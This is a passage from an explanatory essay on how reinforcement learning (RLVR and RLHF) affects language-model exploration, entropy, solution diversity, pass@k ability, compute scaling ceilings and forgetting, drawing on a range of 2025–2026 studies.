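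Encouraging exploration doesn't help every model. In *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), a search procedure that made the model branch out during training clearly hurt the base version of Qwen3 1.7B but not the post-trained version. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that entropy repeatedly surges, rather than only collapsing, when training agents, which act over many steps. A single fall in entropy followed by levelling off may be typical mainly of maths and programming problems that a model answers in one go.

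### Mistakes, wording and methods

A model loses nothing of value when its entropy falls because it has stopped making a dozen different mistakes or has settled on one way of phrasing a proof. But if it stops using a whole method of solving problems, it may lack that method when its usual one fails.

Yu and colleagues separated these cases. In all 12 trained models they compared, entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so much of the variety was in wrong answers. They also sorted correct solutions by method and calculated an effective number of methods, which is 4 if a model uses four methods equally often and about 1.8 if it uses one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each. This number fell in every trained model for which they could report it, so training also removed some useful variety.

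Cheng, Huang and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-14B in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). In 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the model used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before training on maths problems and 2.66 after. The wording of answers can narrow far more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a trained model that began its answers to competition problems in only 3.2 different ways per 16 attempts, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

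Much of this narrowing may be unnecessary. In the same study, the researchers had the base model write the answers but replaced a small number of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This combination gave more varied answers than the trained model and solved more problems over 256 attempts.

### Does RLVR add abilities or narrow the ones a model has?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether exploration levels off, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts. Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on single attempts rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model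 will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, algorithms and kinds of problem. Trained models did better than base models when k was small but worse when it was large. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model's reasoning ability comes from its base model and that RLVR doesn't extend it. They found that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, can extend it.

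Mu and colleagues' results fit this. Ordinary fine-tuning on another model's solutions raised their small model's average pass@k, with k at 64 or 128, from 42.4% to 64.0%. RLVR then raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.5 points, but pass@k fell to 62.9%.

Other studies show that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to work forwards through a problem, backwards, or both. Reinforcement learning improved whichever approach a model had been taught, and a model taught both learned when to use each. Models taught only one made almost no progress on problems that required the other.

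Pass@k is a questionable measure of ability when k is very large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model that tries many different answers can benefit from luck in a way that a more consistent model can't. Correct programs and proofs are much harder to guess.

The main evidence against Yue and colleagues comes from prolonged training. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues' own results are mixed. On maths, training mostly improved single attempts but left pass@1,024 below the base model's. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen3-14B rarely solved at first, maths training raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding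 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still use those approaches occasionally, since an approach it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

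Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make a stronger case that training can produce new abilities. After training on a task about simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B could find solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could also apply the shortcuts it had learned to a type of circuit that had never required them during training. The researchers think reinforcement learning builds dependable strategies from weak ingredients already in the base model.

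Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that RLVR often narrows what a model can do on problems it already solves occasionally, but can widen it on problems where the model almost always failed. The losses and gains can nearly balance. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense training never adds anything new. But training sometimes lets a model do in a few attempts what used to take thousands, which counts as new under a looser definition.

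### Ceilings and training compute

Performance also levels off when researchers plot it against computing power instead of entropy. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with an S-shaped curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, gives the formula as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

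Here R₀ is the score before training, C is the amount of computing power used, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 processor-hours, the score is 0.40 after 1,000 hours, 0.56 after 10,000 and just under 0.60 after 100,000, so the last 90,000 hours add about 0.03.

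The ceiling depends on the model and the training algorithm, so changing either can raise it. Khatri and colleagues show that a method that improves faster early on can still end up below a slower one. They therefore recommend raising the ceiling before trying to speed up training.

An apparent plateau may also be temporary. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and ran it for another 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to early training to predict later performance, and found that the accuracy of these predictions depends on the training data and the subject.

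### Variety after preference training

RLHF narrows a model for a slightly different reason. In RLVR, every correct answer earns the same reward, but a network trained on people's preferences gives nearly every reply a different score. With the standard penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by β, the policy that earns the most gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

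Suppose two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.3. If β is 0.1, the higher-scoring reply becomes about 20 times as likely as the other, since exp(3) ≈ 20. The model will then give that reply 95% of the time, even though people may hardly care which of the two they get.

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues described earlier, ordinary RLHF reduced the share of distinct word sequences in summaries by between 34% and 67%, depending on the model.

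By the same formula, a model rewarded only for correctness and trained to the optimum with this penalty would keep the original relative probabilities of correct answers. Many RLVR runs omit the penalty, as Cui and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues show, in a simplified mathematical model, that training without it leaves only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

### After release

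A released model's weights are normally fixed, so its policy is fixed too, meaning that the same input leads to the same probabilities. In-context learning and saved notes add information without changing how the model responds to a given input, so finding something useful last week won't strengthen a habit of checking unexplained files.

A developer can collect records of a model's work and use them to train its successor. In continual learning, a model would instead keep updating its weights as it gains experience. One obstacle is the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found in smaller networks, and another is forgetting.

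In 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied forgetting by training Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on maths and then testing them on other subjects. Reinforcement learning always improved their maths, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse, even though both had trained on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did more damage, making Gemma worse at everything outside maths.

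The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens all the strategies that work on the training problems and largely keeps the model's preferences among them, while fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the examples. In both cases, a model loses a skill when training weakens the strategies that skill depends on. This suggests that a model learning on the job from the results of its own attempts would forget less than one imitating new examples, but it could still forget.

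The long training runs by Li and colleagues show a different kind of progress, since their model was still improving after 400,000 samples. But the model was trained before release, on a fixed set of problems in one subject. A deployed agent would encounter new subjects in no particular order and often have no automatic check on its answers.

### Low entropy is not a lack of curiosity

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's choices are, while curiosity depends on their purpose. In the slot-machine example, the best player of a ten-pull game always tries arm B first, so its first choice has zero entropy, yet it always finds out what kind of machine B is. A player that picks the first arm by tossing a coin has the highest possible entropy, but half the time its first pull doesn't reveal what kind of machine B is.

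If a model explores only because exploring earns reward, its exploration should level off at the amount that earns the most reward, which may be well above zero. In the maze experiments of Lin and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning, the same general kind of training that usually lowers entropy, more than doubled the number of new squares a model visited after a failed attempt.

Average entropy is also a poor measure of such changes. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens, and at one of them it is evenly split between opening an unexplained file and moving on. That decision adds about 0.0003 to the average. Training could make the agent always or never open the file, and the entropy curve would look the same.

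To find out whether curiosity levels off, researchers would have to give the same test of information-seeking to versions of a model saved at different points in training. Yu and colleagues tested a base model and four later stages of training, but they measured the variety of correct maths solutions. Engländer and colleagues measured something closer to curiosity, but only in finished models. Running their test, or the potion game, on saved versions of one model would show whether its curiosity about its surroundings rises, falls or levels off during training.
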